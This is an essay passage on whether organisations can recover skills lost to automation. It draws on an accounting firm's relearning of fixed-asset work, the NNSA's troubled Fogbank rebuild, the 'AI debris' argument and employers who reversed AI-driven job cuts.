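Under the recovery program, one accountant who had mostly done general accounting spent most of the time on fixed assets and disliked the change. The team's manager valued the regained know-how but said that the manual work used up almost all the profit margin. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the manager still considered the program highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught the team off guard. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but still expected its accountants to understand them.

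### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, an American warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The United States later needed to make it again, but *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost everyone with expertise had retired or left. The factory had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

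The NNSA recognised the danger when it began refurbishing the warheads in 2000. It planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute material. But the factory started about a year late. The NNSA moved money away from the pilot plant in 2003 and restored only some of the work in 2004. It dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its review of an earlier warhead programme had warned staff against assuming they could make something again just because they had made it before.

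In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* draws on a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory to explain the cause. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their version was purer than the original. The warhead's design depended on an impurity, but nobody had recorded that it was needed because nobody had known it mattered. The engineers then changed the process to restore the impurity.

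The NNSA finished its first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late and about eight years after it began preparing to make Fogbank again. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant on stand-by, which included maintaining its technicians' skills while they had no warheads to assemble.

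Lost knowledge was only one cause of the delay. GAO blames poor management and notes that the factory's late start matches the lost year almost exactly. With two full years to practise, the engineers might have found the impurity before the deadline.

The NNSA denies that it forgot anything. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says it had to rebuild its capacity from scratch after closing the factory, and that retirements complicated the task. The agency has a reputation to protect, but its denial is partly right. Nobody could have forgotten the role of the impurity, because nobody had known about it. The old factory could still make the material correctly as long as its process stayed the same.

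Anyone reviving an old method should therefore copy it as exactly as possible, including its apparent flaws, before improving it. The NNSA could not do this fully because the new factory had to meet modern safety standards.

### What made recovery possible

| Condition | Accounting firm | Fogbank |
|---|---|---|
| **People who still knew the work** | A director who was highly skilled in it, and the supplier's consultants | Almost nobody |
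| **Something to test against** | The old program's figures, tax rules and queries from the tax office | Requirements that the material had to meet, and the original material in existing warheads |
| **An institution still standing** | The same firm, with many of the same staff and clients | The agency and its laboratories, but only a pilot plant from the original production |
| **Time** | About two years, during which some clients' figures were wrong | About eight years, with older warheads still in service |

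Balinese farmers satisfied all four conditions when they returned to coordinated planting. Many remembered the schedule, harvests showed whether it worked, temple groups still met, and less than twenty years had passed.

Surviving practitioners make recovery faster, but engineers relearned how to make Fogbank with almost none of them. They succeeded because they could tell a good batch from a bad one, which suggests that a reliable test of the result matters most for recovery. When the only test was an expert's opinion and the experts are gone, people can invent a new method but can't tell whether it is as good as the old one.

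How long an organisation has to recover lost knowledge depends on what it can do in the meantime. The Navy could keep using its old warheads, although it had to replace ageing parts. A hospital that loses its AI system during a cyber-attack needs the knowledge immediately.

These cases probably make recovery look easier than it usually is, because researchers and auditors rarely write about lost knowledge that nobody tried to recover. When the last artisan who could make a certain Indian limestone brick died, nobody was left who could explain how to make it, and no institution had a duty to find out.

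### The "AI debris" argument

In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that withdrawing an AI system doesn't return an organisation to its earlier state, and calls the effects that persist "AI debris". Frimpong identifies six kinds, including lost trust, corrupted data and unresolved responsibility. The most relevant here is "capability debris", a loss of human judgement and expertise. As Frimpong puts it, "The absence of the system does not restore the human capacity it displaced."

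Neither of Frimpong's two cases tests this claim. One is an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark down applications from women. Frimpong says that any lasting effect on Amazon's recruiters is an inference. The other is the Dutch tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud, which led to false accusations against about 26,000 families. A parliamentary inquiry documented the harm but did not measure whether officials had become worse at judging benefit claims.

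The accounting firm that Frimpong cites is better evidence. Removing the program did not bring back the skill, and the firm's figures went wrong until staff deliberately relearned the work. Because they could relearn it, the loss was not permanent. Similarly, in the Fogbank case, reopening production after a factory closed did not restore the ability to make the material.

The direct evidence from medicine supports the claim less strongly. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, experienced doctors were not significantly worse at finding polyps after losing AI than before they had it. They had kept doing the examinations, whereas the accountants had stopped doing the calculations. The argument is therefore more convincing for systems that take over a whole task than for those that assist people who are still doing it.

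Frimpong proposes a checklist for retiring AI systems that includes preserving evidence of their decisions and naming who is responsible afterwards. That evidence would help staff relearn the work, as the old program's figures helped the accountants. The accounting firm also needed a list, made while the program was still running, of everything it did without being asked. Organisations may have little time to prepare such a list, because a supplier or a court can end a system's use at short notice.

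### Employers who reversed AI replacements

Some employers have reversed decisions to replace people with AI. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The employees' union challenged the cuts, saying call volumes were rising, and in August the bank apologised and reversed the decision. In 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again, after its chief executive said focusing on cost had lowered quality.

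Neither case shows whether lost knowledge can be recovered. The bank reversed its decision within weeks, before its staff could lose any skill. Klarna could recruit from a large pool of people still answering customers elsewhere.

A survey suggests that such reversals are common. *What You Lose in the Tunnel* (Brown, 2026), a technology consultant's newsletter, reports a February 2026 survey by Careerminds, a company that helps laid-off staff find new work. It covered 600 human-resources professionals whose organisations had made redundancies in the previous year. Of those whose cuts were mainly due to AI, 32.7 per cent had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles, and 54.6 per cent said the cuts had not been worth making because the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected. These are opinions about jobs, and do not show whether the same people came back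 or whether they had lost any ability.

Brown also argues that AI replacements may be harder to reverse than outsourcing. When a company outsourced its computing department, another company's employees kept practising the work, so the first company could later buy the knowledge back. When a machine does the work, Brown argues, nobody keeps practising, so there is nobody to hire.

The accounting firm is a partial exception, because it bought back knowledge from the program's supplier. The supplier's staff understood tax law well enough to write the rules into software and update them when the law changed. But the supplier of an AI system that learned from records may employ nobody who can do the work. Before signing a contract, a buyer could ask which of the supplier's staff could do the job by hand.

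### Signs that a loss can still be reversed

A manager can look for several signs before deciding whether to rebuild a skill:

- Somebody can still do the work without the system. The manager has to watch this person do it, because the accountants did not realise how much they had lost until they tried.
- Staff can explain a result without referring to the system. When the accounting firm's director asked where some figures came from, an accountant answered that they came from the program's report.
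- The organisation still has examples of the work from before the system arrived.
- It can still run the old system, or at least open its past results.
- It can check a result quickly without relying on the system or on experts' opinions.
- Some people still do the work by hand, even if they work for a supplier or another employer.

The first sign can disappear quickly if only one person has the skill. Suppose each skilled employee has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in any year. If there is only one, the chance that they are still there after five years is 44 per cent. If there are five, the chance that at least one remains is 95 per cent after five years and 67 per cent after ten. These figures assume that people leave independently, which is optimistic. At the accounting firm, the employee who knew most was unhappy about the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

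### Could AI speed up recovery?

AI might help most with the kind of work the accountants did, inferring a program's method from its old forms and figures. Today's AI systems could probably do much of that in hours. If the organisation has kept a working copy of the retired system, an AI agent could also feed it thousands of invented cases and see which details change the answer. This is a reason to keep a copy, or to run those cases before a supplier switches the system off.

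Fogbank would have been harder, because the records contained no mention that the impurity mattered. An AI system might have suggested comparing the new material with the old one early on, but engineers would still have had to make and test each batch. Better computing also made it more realistic to replace the material without recovering the lost method. According to GAO, Los Alamos's simulations were not good enough in 2000 to establish that a substitute would work as well as Fogbank, but by 2007 they had improved enough for the NNSA to try developing one.

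Many organisations need only a substitute for the lost practice. Nobody can be sure of rediscovering the exact recipe for the lost limestone brick, but AI could help builders search for an equally strong and weatherproof mixture, which they could then test. This works less well if the old practice had effects that nobody thought to test for.

Recovering a method is also different from recovering a skill. If an AI system had given the accountants a complete written method in 2015, their clients would probably have seen fewer errors. But the accountants would still have had to work through cases themselves before they could tell whether the method was right.
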